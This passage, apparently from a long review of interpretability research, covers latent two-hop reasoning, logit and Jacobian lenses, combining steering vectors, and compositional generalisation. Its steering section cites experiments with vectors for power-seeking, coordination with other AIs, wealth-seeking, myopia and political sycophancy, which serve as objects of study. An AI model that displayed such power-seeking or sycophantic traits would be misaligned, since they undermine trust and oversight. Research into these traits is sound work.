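Subramani ran each of these prompts 20 or 50 times and estimated the limit at roughly four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol. These estimates come from a small set of handwritten questions.

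Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times without writing any text in between. In an ordinary transformer, the middle answer, such as "Scorsese", may emerge only in a late layer, after the layers that retrieve facts about people have already run.

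A 2024 experiment supports this explanation. Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from late layers back into earlier ones and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that looping helped small transformers use facts in the second step that had appeared only in isolation during training. But neither result concerns Astra, and Subramani notes that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping.

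A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model followed the chain. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that on some long but simple tests, Astra can predict the final result from statistical patterns without doing every step. On factual questions, a model may have seen the first and last items together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions for which this was likely. The best models then combined the facts in 80% of cases when the middle answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

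In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o learned invented facts through additional training, so they had no text to rely on that linked the first item directly to the final answer. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. These successes are good evidence that models can chain facts internally.

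### Reading the middle answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the middle answer by applying the logit lens to the hidden states of Llama 3 3B at every layer and every token of the question. Merullo and colleagues had used the lens on a one-step question and seen "Poland" replaced by "Warsaw". If a model answers a chained question step by step, the middle answer should likewise rise in the ranking before the final answer does.

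They scored each middle answer by its reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth) and took the highest score in any layer. Some chains work in either order, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it, so for these they counted either middle answer. They included only questions where the model answered both the individual steps and the full question correctly. They dropped six tasks with fewer than ten such questions, leaving 12 tasks.

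When the task was to find a word's antonym and then translate it into Spanish, the English antonym clearly appeared before the Spanish answer. For "bogus", the chain would run through "authentic" to "auténtico". In the film task, the lens showed no sign of the director before the birth year. Even tasks with the same structure could differ. Adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling.

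In 82% of the questions, the middle answer either reached the top two or never reached the top ten. Almost all the questions about antonyms in Spanish were in the first group and almost all the film questions were in the second, while the questions that involved adding 100 and doubling were more evenly spread.

Whether the model went through the middle answer had little to do with its accuracy. In Llama 3 3B, how strongly the middle answer appeared explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks. Within a task, the middle answer often appeared just as clearly when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. In these cases, the model had apparently completed the first step but failed at the second.

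Brauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much larger DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using addition questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The logit lens showed both numbers and then their sum when a model answered correctly, but only the two numbers when it answered wrongly.

### A constant vector marks a shortcut

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the visible route depends on the geometry of the embeddings. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit a single translation vector from inputs to final answers. They represented each input, such as a film's title, by the average of its token embeddings, and each answer by the unembedding vector of its first token. They then added the translation vector to each remaining input and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the correct answer's vector.

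The middle answer showed up less in tasks that the translation fitted better. In Llama 3 3B, the fit accounted for 65% of this variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). In four other models, including two from the OLMo 2 family, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a well-represented relation as a single unit, even if people would divide it into two, and needs the chain only for relations that it doesn't represent well enough to apply at once. This would explain why a common offset is associated with tasks that the model solves directly rather than step by step, which may seem surprising because such an offset usually counts as evidence that a model represents a relation in an orderly way. The explanation also fits the sum r + s from the start of this section, which skips the director.

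But the fitted vector cannot explain how the model finds the year in the film task. Adding a constant to the average embedding of "Cape" and "Fear" could hardly single out 1942. Films by different directors can also share an answer, so no single vector can map every film exactly to its year. The model must retrieve the year in its layers, whatever the geometry of its embeddings.

A good fit may instead mean that the possible answers lie close together. Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and only the first token counts as the target, so all directors born in the 1940s share a target. Suppose two targets are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their average, (10, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both, so predicting the average for every film scores almost perfectly without distinguishing the two answers. Spanish translations of antonyms are far more varied, so predicting their average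 should work less well.

A further analysis by Khandelwal and Pavlick is consistent with this. They fitted separate translations to the two steps and checked how well each fit predicted the route. r² was 0.51 for the second step, which has the same answers as the whole chain, but only 0.02 for the first. Comparing each translation with a constant guess of the average answer would show how much of the result depends on the inputs.

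The number of tasks is also small. With 12 independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.65 would run from about 0.19 to 0.89. But these tasks are not independent, since three of them translate antonyms and two end in a birth year. Similar results in other models show that the pattern isn't limited to one network, but they come from the same tasks.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also replaced the translation with a general linear map, which works for many relations that have no common offset. Its fit predicted the route less well, with an average r² of 0.53 across the five models, compared with 0.66 for translations. In OLMo 2 7B the two were equal, at 0.75. Some of the difference may be because 100 examples are too few to determine a full matrix.

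### Missing or only unreadable?

The logit lens can miss a middle answer that the model has computed. It ranks single tokens, so Khandelwal and Pavlick had to look for a name by its first token, such as "Martin". A hidden state might represent Scorsese without making "Martin" a likely next token. Antonyms are often single tokens, which makes them easier to find. This difference alone could explain why the model appears to compute the middle answer in the antonym tasks but not in the film task.

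Khandelwal and Pavlick checked their results with another readout, which inserts a hidden state into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records which token the model repeats next. Tasks that had shown a middle step generally still showed one. But the link with geometry was much weaker, with an r² of 0.30 for translations and 0.34 for linear maps, so the strength of the central result depends on the readout.

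A team at Anthropic developed a more sensitive readout, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It multiplies a hidden state by a matrix that approximates the average effect of all the later layers, then applies the unembedding. *J-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

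The Anthropic team found that the Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-step questions in general. The standard Jacobian lens has the same problem with long names, so the team made vectors for whole words by averaging hidden states from passages that lead up to each word. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector for the "Beethoven" one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the two names could not do this.

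Such swaps also test whether a model uses the middle answer. When the team swapped the hidden state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps made the expected new answer the model's top choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

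The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would prove little about the middle step. To test this, the team also swapped the vectors for the final answers. Swapping the middle answer took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

Khandelwal and Pavlick's own causal test gave less clear results. They used pairs of tasks with the same first step, such as antonyms in German and antonyms in Spanish. For example, one could copy a hidden state from the German task for "philosophical", where the middle answer is "practical", into the Spanish task for "bogus". If the copied state carries the middle answer, the model should favour the Spanish word for "practical", which neither prompt asked for.

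In the antonym tasks, the average score of this new answer rose by 0.20, so the copied states carried some of the middle answer. But the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, so the copying mostly disrupted the model. The score of the German word for "practical" also rose by 0.24, so the state contained either that answer or information about translating into German. Effects were smaller in the tasks about products and their companies, though larger where the company had appeared in the lens output. In the arithmetic tasks, the copied state mainly carried over the other question's final answer.

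The team at Anthropic used questions that describe the middle answer, like "the animal that spins webs", while Khandelwal and Pavlick left such descriptions out because they might encourage a model to use the chain. A model could therefore recall the director when the question mentions one, but go straight to the year when it sees only titles and years. The steps may also not happen in a strict order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that the words read so far can directly bring up facts for a later step, while other facts build up from layer to layer, and that the two processes reinforce each other.

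The film task had no partner task with the same first step, so the causal test did not cover the clearest example of a direct route. A vector for Scorsese's whole name, like the one for Tchaikovsky, would make that test possible. If replacing it with another director's vector changed the predicted birth year, the model must have been using the director's identity, even though it did not show up in the logit lens.

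## Can two vectors be added so that each keeps its effect?

The shortcut from films to birth years, which adds the vectors for two relations, works only if each vector has the same effect when the other is present. The same condition applies when someone wants two changes at once, such as an answer that is both short and in German. The simplest method is to add both vectors to the hidden state:

h → h + au + bv

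Here u and v are steering vectors of length 1, and a and b are their strengths.

### When two directions overlap

The dot product with u gives the distance that the sum moves the hidden state along u:

u · (au + bv) = a + b cos(u, v)

Suppose we add au and bv, where u and v are unit vectors. The sum's component is a + b cos(u, v) along u and b + a cos(u, v) along v. Adding one vector leaves the component along the other unchanged only if the two are orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.

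Steering vectors for related traits can be far from orthogonal. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a similarity of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found 0.87 between seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, but only 0.03 between seeking wealth and myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. With strengths of 1, the push along the first vector of each pair is:

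| Pair | Cosine similarity | Adding both | Adding the first, subtracting the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Casual, empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Power, coordination | 0.87 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| Wealth, myopia | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

Choosing different strengths can correct for the overlap. For power and coordination, a = 4.11 and b = −3.58 give a push of 1 along the first vector and 0 along the second. But the combined vector is twice as long as u alone, and longer vectors disturb the model more. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) applies this kind of correction to directions with overlaps of 0.7 to 0.85, and notes that it is exact for the geometry but not for the generated text.

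The calculation also assumes that later layers read each property along the same direction that the experimenter adds. The "cat" and "happy" vectors in the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.71, yet a linear readout separates them exactly. Side effects can also be smaller than the overlap suggests. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.601, but steering towards "nervous" changed the "careless" score only 18% as much as it changed the "nervous" score.

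### Orthogonal vectors can still interact

Transformers rescale the hidden state before each layer uses it, and this alone can make orthogonal vectors interfere. Suppose the hidden state is (0, 0, 1) and the next layer first divides it by its length. Adding (3, 0, 0) makes the first coordinate 0.95 after the division. Adding (0, 3, 0) as well lowers it to 0.69. A feedforward neuron can also make the vectors interfere without any rescaling. If it computes max(0, x + y − 4) from the first two coordinates, it outputs 0 with either vector alone but 2 with both.

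*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that normalisation weakened a single steering vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Steering at layer 24 worked less well than steering at layer 25. Inserting the vector just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 removed most of the difference.

Training can also link two behaviours whose vectors are orthogonal. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictional character that loves owls and acacia trees. Adding a vector for preferring owls then made the model name the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60% of answers. The rate still reached 70% after the team removed the acacia direction from the owl vector. Without training on the documents, the owl vector had no such effect. Both percentages are the best from many layers and strengths, so the difference between them means little,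 but the side effect clearly did not depend on overlap between the two vectors.

### Combining "last" with "capital"

Todd and colleagues tested in 2023 whether function vectors for simple tasks could be combined into one for a harder task. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to name its capital (Rome), and a third is to copy the last item (France). Each task consists of choosing an item and doing something with it. If a function vector is the sum of a vector for each part, then

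last + capital = (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy)

The subtraction is necessary because the first two vectors also contain "copy" and "first". The arithmetic is the same as in the king and queen parallelogram, with tasks in place of words. Todd and colleagues added the resulting vector to GPT-J's hidden state on prompts without examples. They compared this with putting ten examples of the full task in the prompt, and with using a function vector extracted from such examples.

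| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

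The combined vector did better than the ten examples on three tasks: first letters, capitals and companies. GPT-J may have had trouble inferring from the examples that only the last item mattered, whereas the combined vector got the selection of the last item from the simpler copying task. For past tenses and plurals, the combined vector did much worse than the examples, but so did the extracted vector, so the addition probably didn't cause the gap. Translation is the only task on which the combined vector did worse than the extracted one.

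Todd and colleagues suggest that separate mechanisms choose a word and transform it, and that one vector can trigger both. All eight tasks combine a choice with a transformation, so they don't show whether two transformations, such as finding an antonym and translating it, can be added. Wang and colleagues found that the vectors from single examples add up almost linearly, but they leave open how the sum interacts with later layers.

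### One layer or several

Combining steering vectors for behaviours has given mixed results. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, made vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: myopia, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy (telling users what fits their politics). They combined all five into one vector in eight ways and injected it at a single layer. Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Steering on immigration often had the opposite effect, and some combinations made the model give nearly the same answer to every question. Some loss of effect is unsurprising because half of the combinations used the mean of the five vectors, which gives each vector only a fifth of the strength it would have in their sum.

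Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, had more success with Phi-3. In one test they steered for a format and a short answer at once, and in another for lowercase text that avoids a given word. Each time, the model followed both instructions more often than without steering. They injected each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, because van der Weij and colleagues had failed when using a single layer.

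The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Van der Weij and colleagues also injected each of the five vectors at a different layer, from 11 to 15. The myopia and wealth-seeking vectors then worked about as well as they had alone. The agreeableness and immigration vectors had weaker and less stable effects, and the sycophancy vector had barely worked even alone. Stolfo and colleagues never tried injecting their vectors together at a single layer, so their success doesn't show that separating them was necessary.

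Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) found that adding vectors at separate layers can cause a different problem (*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*). The first vector changes the hidden states that reach the second, which was computed on an unsteered model. When they chained vectors for personality traits in this way, Llama-3-8B became incoherent before its personality changed much. To remedy this, they made each later vector from a mixture of normal and already steered hidden states. However, their vectors were the weights of linear classifiers, which steered much worse than differences of means in the AxBench comparison, so the failure may not apply to other kinds of vector.

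The most direct comparison comes from Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They made vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions or emojis, and applied two at a time to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another model scored the style and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. The table gives the loss in style score compared with using one vector, followed by coherence:

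| Method | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean, with tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, even those that injected the vectors at separate layers or removed the overlap between them. When two styles worked best at different layers, the first three methods all did the same thing, injecting each vector at its own layer. With four vectors on realistic writing tasks, most methods produced little or none of the requested style.

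### Short answers in other languages

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier failures came from poorly chosen layers and strengths. They tested steering language and conciseness together on Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and on Qwen2.5 14B and 32B.

Each vector is the difference between two average hidden states, taken at the last position before the model starts its answer. For language, the team subtracted the average for 260 English sentences from the average for 260 sentences in the target language. For conciseness, they used 540 pairs of prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". They scaled all vectors to length 1, then tried four layers and five strengths for each attribute separately. The language vector worked best early in the network and the conciseness vector nearer the middle. In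 the smaller Llama model, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

The evaluation used 70 English questions and measured how often the answer was in the target language, how relevant and coherent it was, and how much shorter it was than a baseline answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of these three measures, so a low value on any of them reduces the score more than it would reduce an ordinary mean. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

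Average scores for steering were generally lower than those for a prompt that asked for a brief answer in the target language. Results also varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B did worst. Even an answer that Kang and colleagues present as a success was incomplete. The smaller Llama model was asked in English how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. It gave a short reply in German, saying that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness and no pain, but left out herd immunity.

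The language and conciseness vectors were nearly orthogonal in most layers, with a slight positive cosine similarity in late layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the uneven results and that vectors may need to be orthogonal to be combined. Across the languages they tested, large losses from adding a second vector tended to occur where the cosine similarity was further from zero. They call this preliminary support and acknowledge the relationship is imperfect.

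### Does orthogonality explain the successes?

The overlap that Kang and colleagues point to appears in late layers, but they injected the vectors in early and middle ones. The overlap was also larger for languages whose text the model splits into more tokens, and the conciseness score counts tokens. If the baseline is the model's usual English answer of 200 tokens, a 50-token reply scores 0.75. The same reply in a language that needs twice as many tokens scores 0.5. Higher token counts could therefore lower the score and raise the cosine similarity without either causing the other.

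A similar problem affects any comparison between pairs of attributes. Unrelated attributes tend to have nearly orthogonal vectors, as random directions do in high dimensions. They also tend to be compatible in the text, since an answer can easily be both short and in German. Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy, its warmth score fell from 61.5% to 26.5%, and adding a warmth vector raised it only to 30%. They suspect that some of the examples used to make the vectors showed both traits.

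A better test changes the geometry but keeps the behaviours the same. Ogasawara and colleagues did this by describing each hidden state by how much of each steering vector it contains, then setting those amounts to chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount. With this method, warmth reached 43% in the example above. For five pairs of strongly correlated vectors, they also measured how much the score for one behaviour varied as they changed the strength of the other vector. The average variation fell by almost half, from 1.51 with ordinary addition to 0.83 with the new method.

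Much of this improvement seems to come from setting the amounts rather than from orthogonality. When the team set the amounts one after the other without making the directions orthogonal, the variation was 0.98 for the first behaviour and 0.36 for the second, an average below 0.83. Orthogonality mainly made the order irrelevant. The new method also reduced the effect of the myopia vector on wealth-seeking from 0.57 to 0.22, although those two vectors were already almost orthogonal.

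The results for ordinary addition are also hard to explain by overlap alone. The wealth-seeking score varied by 0.78 when the team changed the strength of the power vector, which has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the wealth vector. It varied by 0.57 when they changed the strength of the myopia vector, whose similarity is only 0.03. If overlap were the only cause, changing the myopia vector's strength should have had almost no effect on the score. Some of the variation may come from the high strengths tested, which reached twice the range where steering worked best.

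So overlap is probably one cause of interference, but low overlap doesn't guarantee success, and overlap doesn't explain most of the difference between pairs. Removing overlap can also do harm. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for traits such as agreeableness and openness were correlated, and that forcing all the trait directions to be orthogonal made steering much less effective. The paper attributes this to some traits sharing features that the model needs to produce coherent text.

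## Does linear structure let a model handle combinations it has not seen?

When familiar parts appear together for the first time, a model has to combine them without someone adding steering vectors by hand. For example, a network trained on red circles, blue circles and blue squares may then be given its first red square. If it recognises both the colour and the shape, it shows compositional generalisation. The possible combinations form a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape, in which some cells never appear in training. The small transformers that completed held-out analogies also filled in missing cells, but they usually had only one transformation to learn.

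### A grid with a missing cell

Suppose the vector for an image is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Changing blue to red then adds the same offset to a circle as to a square, so the seen cells determine the missing one:

red square = red circle − blue circle + blue square

This is the parallelogram rule with pictures in place of words. But image models don't usually do this subtraction. They apply a separate linear classifier for each property, and training adjusts the classifier's weights using only the seen cells. The usual training method pushes the boundary towards the position that is as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. The table shows three arrangements in which the red square is the missing cell:

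| Arrangement | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, at right angles | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Additive, slanted | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Not additive | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 3) |

In all three arrangements, training on the first three cells puts the boundary between blue and red where the first coordinate is 1. The classifier labels the red square correctly in the first arrangement but labels it blue in the other two.

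The colour can still be read perfectly in every arrangement. In the second, the weights (2, 1.5) give both red cells a score of 4 and both blue cells a score of 0. In the third, the first coordinate plus 0.3 times the second is above 1 for both red cells and below 1 for both blue ones. A classifier trained on all four cells could find these solutions, but three cells don't determine them. In the slanted arrangement, additive parts may not be enough for a classifier to generalise. The parallelogram rule finds the red square exactly, but the ordinary classifier fails because the colour and shape offsets have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

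### Two combinations per value

If the embedding of a combination is the sum of vectors for its parts, a few combinations can determine the rest. Suppose the training images show red circles and squares, blue squares and triangles, and green triangles and circles. Subtracting the embedding of a blue square from that of a red square gives the step from blue to red. Adding that step to a blue triangle's embedding gives the embedding of the missing red triangle. The other two missing combinations, blue circle and green square, can be computed in the same way.

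Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that a linear classifier can get every unseen combination right after seeing each value in only two combinations, however many values there are. The parts must also be independent, so that n colours and n shapes together span 2n − 1 dimensions. This fails if, for example, ten sizes all lie along one line. The seen combinations must also connect all the values. If red and blue appear only as circles and squares, while green and yellow appear only as triangles and stars, every value has two combinations but no seen combination connects the two groups.

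Networks don't start with additive parts. One experiment tested when they learn them by training ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on simple pictures. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations during training, accuracy was near 100% on seen combinations but often far lower on unseen ones. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78% on unseen combinations.

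With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still fell by 60–80% on unseen combinations. However, each value appeared in only one combination in this experiment. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, no number of images can show which feature the label "red" refers to. The result would be more informative with two combinations per value.

Showing a larger share of the combinations helped much more:

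| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe trained on all combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | Chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

Additive structure became strong only in the last stage, when a sum of parts explained over 80% of the variation in the vectors. The middle stage resembles the third arrangement above, where the properties are readable but a classifier trained on the seen cells can still fail on new ones. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because the team used the test set to choose the best checkpoint. Additive structure and accuracy both rose with the variety of the data, so the experiment can't show that additive structure caused the higher accuracy.

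### How stable classifiers force right angles

A year later, the same three researchers asked the reverse question. If a model does handle every new combination, must its vectors be additive? Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) answer yes, under certain conditions, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They keep the network that produces the vectors fixed and train a linear classifier for each property on different sets of seen cells. They set three requirements:

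- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some region of the space that the classifiers assign to it.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any allowed set of cells are right on the whole grid.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers properties with two values each. With two colours and two shapes, the allowed sets are any three of the four colour-shape combinations.

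1. Training leads to the boundary with the widest margin. We can scale the colour classifier so that the nearest red point scores +1 and the nearest blue point scores −1. If the red square is missing, the red circle is the only red point, so it must score +1. If the red circle is missing, the same applies to the red square. Stability makes the classifier the same in both cases, so both red cells score +1. By the same argument, both blue cells score −1, and on the shape classifier both squares score +1 and both circles −1.
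2. The colour weights point along the shortest line between the red and blue groups. Without the red square, this line runs from the red circle to a point some fraction λ of the way from the blue circle to the blue square. Without the blue square, it runs from a point some fraction γ of the way from the red circle to the red square, and ends at the blue circle.
3. The classifier is the same in both cases, so these two lines are the same step from red to blue. But the first raises the shape score by 2λ and the second lowers it by 2γ. Neither fraction can be negative, so both are zero. The line therefore joins the red circle to the blue circle, two cells that differ only in colour.
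4. The same argument gives the same step from the red square to the blue square. Changing colour thus adds the same offset to both shapes, which makes the vectors additive.
5. Changing shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape offset is at right angles to the colour weights. Those weights point along the colour offset, so the two offsets are orthogonal.

With m properties, the argument works for any set of 2^(m−1) + 1 cells, which is one more than half of them. It also works for any set of m + 1 cells containing a starting cell and the m cells that differ from it in one property. Conversely, if the parts are additive and orthogonal, training on any of these sets gives classifiers that meet all three requirements.

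Divisibility alone sets a minimum number of dimensions. Three straight lines can cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. In general, m properties need at least m dimensions. This minimum does not grow with the number of values per property, because even a hundred sizes can lie along one line. The minimum is higher if each classifier must give one fixed score for every match and another for every mismatch. With n values per property, it is then 1 + m(n − 1) dimensions, or 991 for ten properties with a hundred values each.

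These bounds assume that every property has a value in every image and that all combinations can occur. They are consistent with Garg and colleagues' result that a network can store more features than it has dimensions when only a few are active at once.

### How additive are real image models?

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in three families of image models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images varied in four to seven properties, such as an animal's species, size, texture and background. To estimate the part for "small", for example, they averaged the vectors of all images of small objects and subtracted the overall average.

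Sums of these parts explained 40–60% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The scores cover only the directions that linear classifiers for these properties used, rescaled so that a few large directions could not dominate. Even among these directions, the sums left around half of the variation unexplained.

The parts for different properties were also only approximately orthogonal. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the embedding size of one of the CLIP models, it would be about 0.03. Training evidently makes the parts more orthogonal, but they still overlap more than random directions would.

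Models with more additive vectors were more accurate on unseen combinations. In the main test, classifiers were trained on 10% of all combinations and tested on another 10%. The pattern held when other shares of the combinations were used for training, but it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum. A model may therefore need only roughly additive vectors to handle most new combinations.

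The 2025 paper used a stricter test, which estimated the parts from just two combinations per value. Uselis and colleagues found that in every dataset the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on some properties, but no model was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes.

### What "requires" depends on

The theorem depends heavily on stability. Uselis and colleagues found arrangements without it in which linear classifiers get every cell right, although a sum of parts explains as little as 32% of the variation. Such arrangements exist even with arbitrarily many values per property. But exact stability is a strict condition, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. Two classifiers that give the same answers with slightly different confidence violate it. A version of the theorem that allows small differences would be more relevant to real models.

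The need for right angles also depends on the training method, because it comes from training classifiers directly on the seen cells with gradient descent. In the slanted arrangement, a procedure that first estimated the colour and shape parts could work out the missing cell and then train a correct classifier. When the classes are separable, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weights, so the probabilities never fully settle. The proof uses the boundary that training approaches, at a fixed scale.

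The theorem assumes that the network stays fixed and only the classifiers are retrained, whereas in practice developers usually train the whole network once on one dataset. The theorem also doesn't cover images with several objects. A picture of a red circle and a blue square contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue circle and a red square, so if each picture's vector is just the sum of the vectors for those parts, the two pictures get the same vector. The paper acknowledges that its description of an image leaves out which attribute belongs to which object.

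The algebra applies to any fixed set of vectors with a linear classifier for each property, whether or not the vectors represent images. A language model's output step is also linear, but it chooses among tokens instead of classifying each property separately. The model's middle layers feed into non-linear computation. So the theorem gives a reason to look for additive, orthogonal parts in language models, but it doesn't prove that the models need them.

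### Angles and errors in language models

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to use the vectors of separate concepts to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. For example, to predict whether a model could name the capital of Spain in Spanish, they compared the hidden state for the English question with the directions along which Spanish text varies most.

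To score a combination, they found the concept vector that overlapped most with the others, measuring overlap by the absolute value of the cosine similarity. They first subtracted the average hidden state for each broad group of prompts, because hidden states otherwise cluster by things like prompt type. When overlap was higher, models made more errors in recalling facts in other languages and in answering questions that chain two facts. The same was true of small models trained from scratch on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice".

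When the directions of two features overlap, a model can still read each feature separately, as the slanted arrangement shows, but the readings are more sensitive to noise. Suppose the directions have length 1 and cosine similarity c. The shortest weight vector that reads the first feature exactly and ignores the second has length 1/√(1 − c²). Random noise in the hidden state is amplified by the same factor, which is 1.25 for a similarity of 0.6 and 3.2 for a similarity of 0.95.

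Overlap between concept vectors is a plausible reason for the errors, but the evidence is correlational. As with steering vectors, concepts whose vectors overlap may be harder to combine for other reasons.

### Reading the parts of a task

A task can have parts, just as an input can have a colour and a shape. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial tasks from a set of modules, each a matrix of weights. For each task, they added the matrices of a few modules in given proportions and used the result in a small network to compute the right answers. They gave the model an input and a description of the task, and tested it on combinations of modules that were not in training.

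Most of the experiments used multilayer perceptrons, stacks of feedforward layers without attention. Larger models and more training tasks led to success on new combinations, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Transformers needed even fewer training tasks. But the training tasks had to cover the modules well. Performance dropped when some modules were rare, or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest, like the two separate blocks of colours and shapes above.

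The team then used a linear decoder to read the modules of held-out tasks from the model's hidden layers. Across six ways of describing the task, the decoder's performance accounted for 84–93% of the variation in success between models. When the description consisted only of worked examples, a linear decoder could not recover the modules from the examples directly, but it could from the hidden layer of a successful model, with an R² of 0.90. The model had evidently inferred the modules and represented them linearly.

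Some models failed on new combinations even when they were given the parts in linear form. When the input listed the modules explicitly, the models that failed had lost some of this information in their deeper layers. The image networks also failed on many new combinations, although a probe could read every property. The two results may differ because Uselis's team trained that probe on all combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues scored theirs on held-out tasks, a more demanding test of the model's structure because the decoder has to work on new combinations.

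The decoding results shown for these artificial tasks come from perceptrons, so they are only indirect evidence about transformers. But the team found a similar pattern in four image generators given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes, wearing a Hawaiian shirt. Across types of prompt, differences in how well a linear decoder could read the requested elements accounted for 49–76% of the variation in the generators' success.

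### From cities to countries

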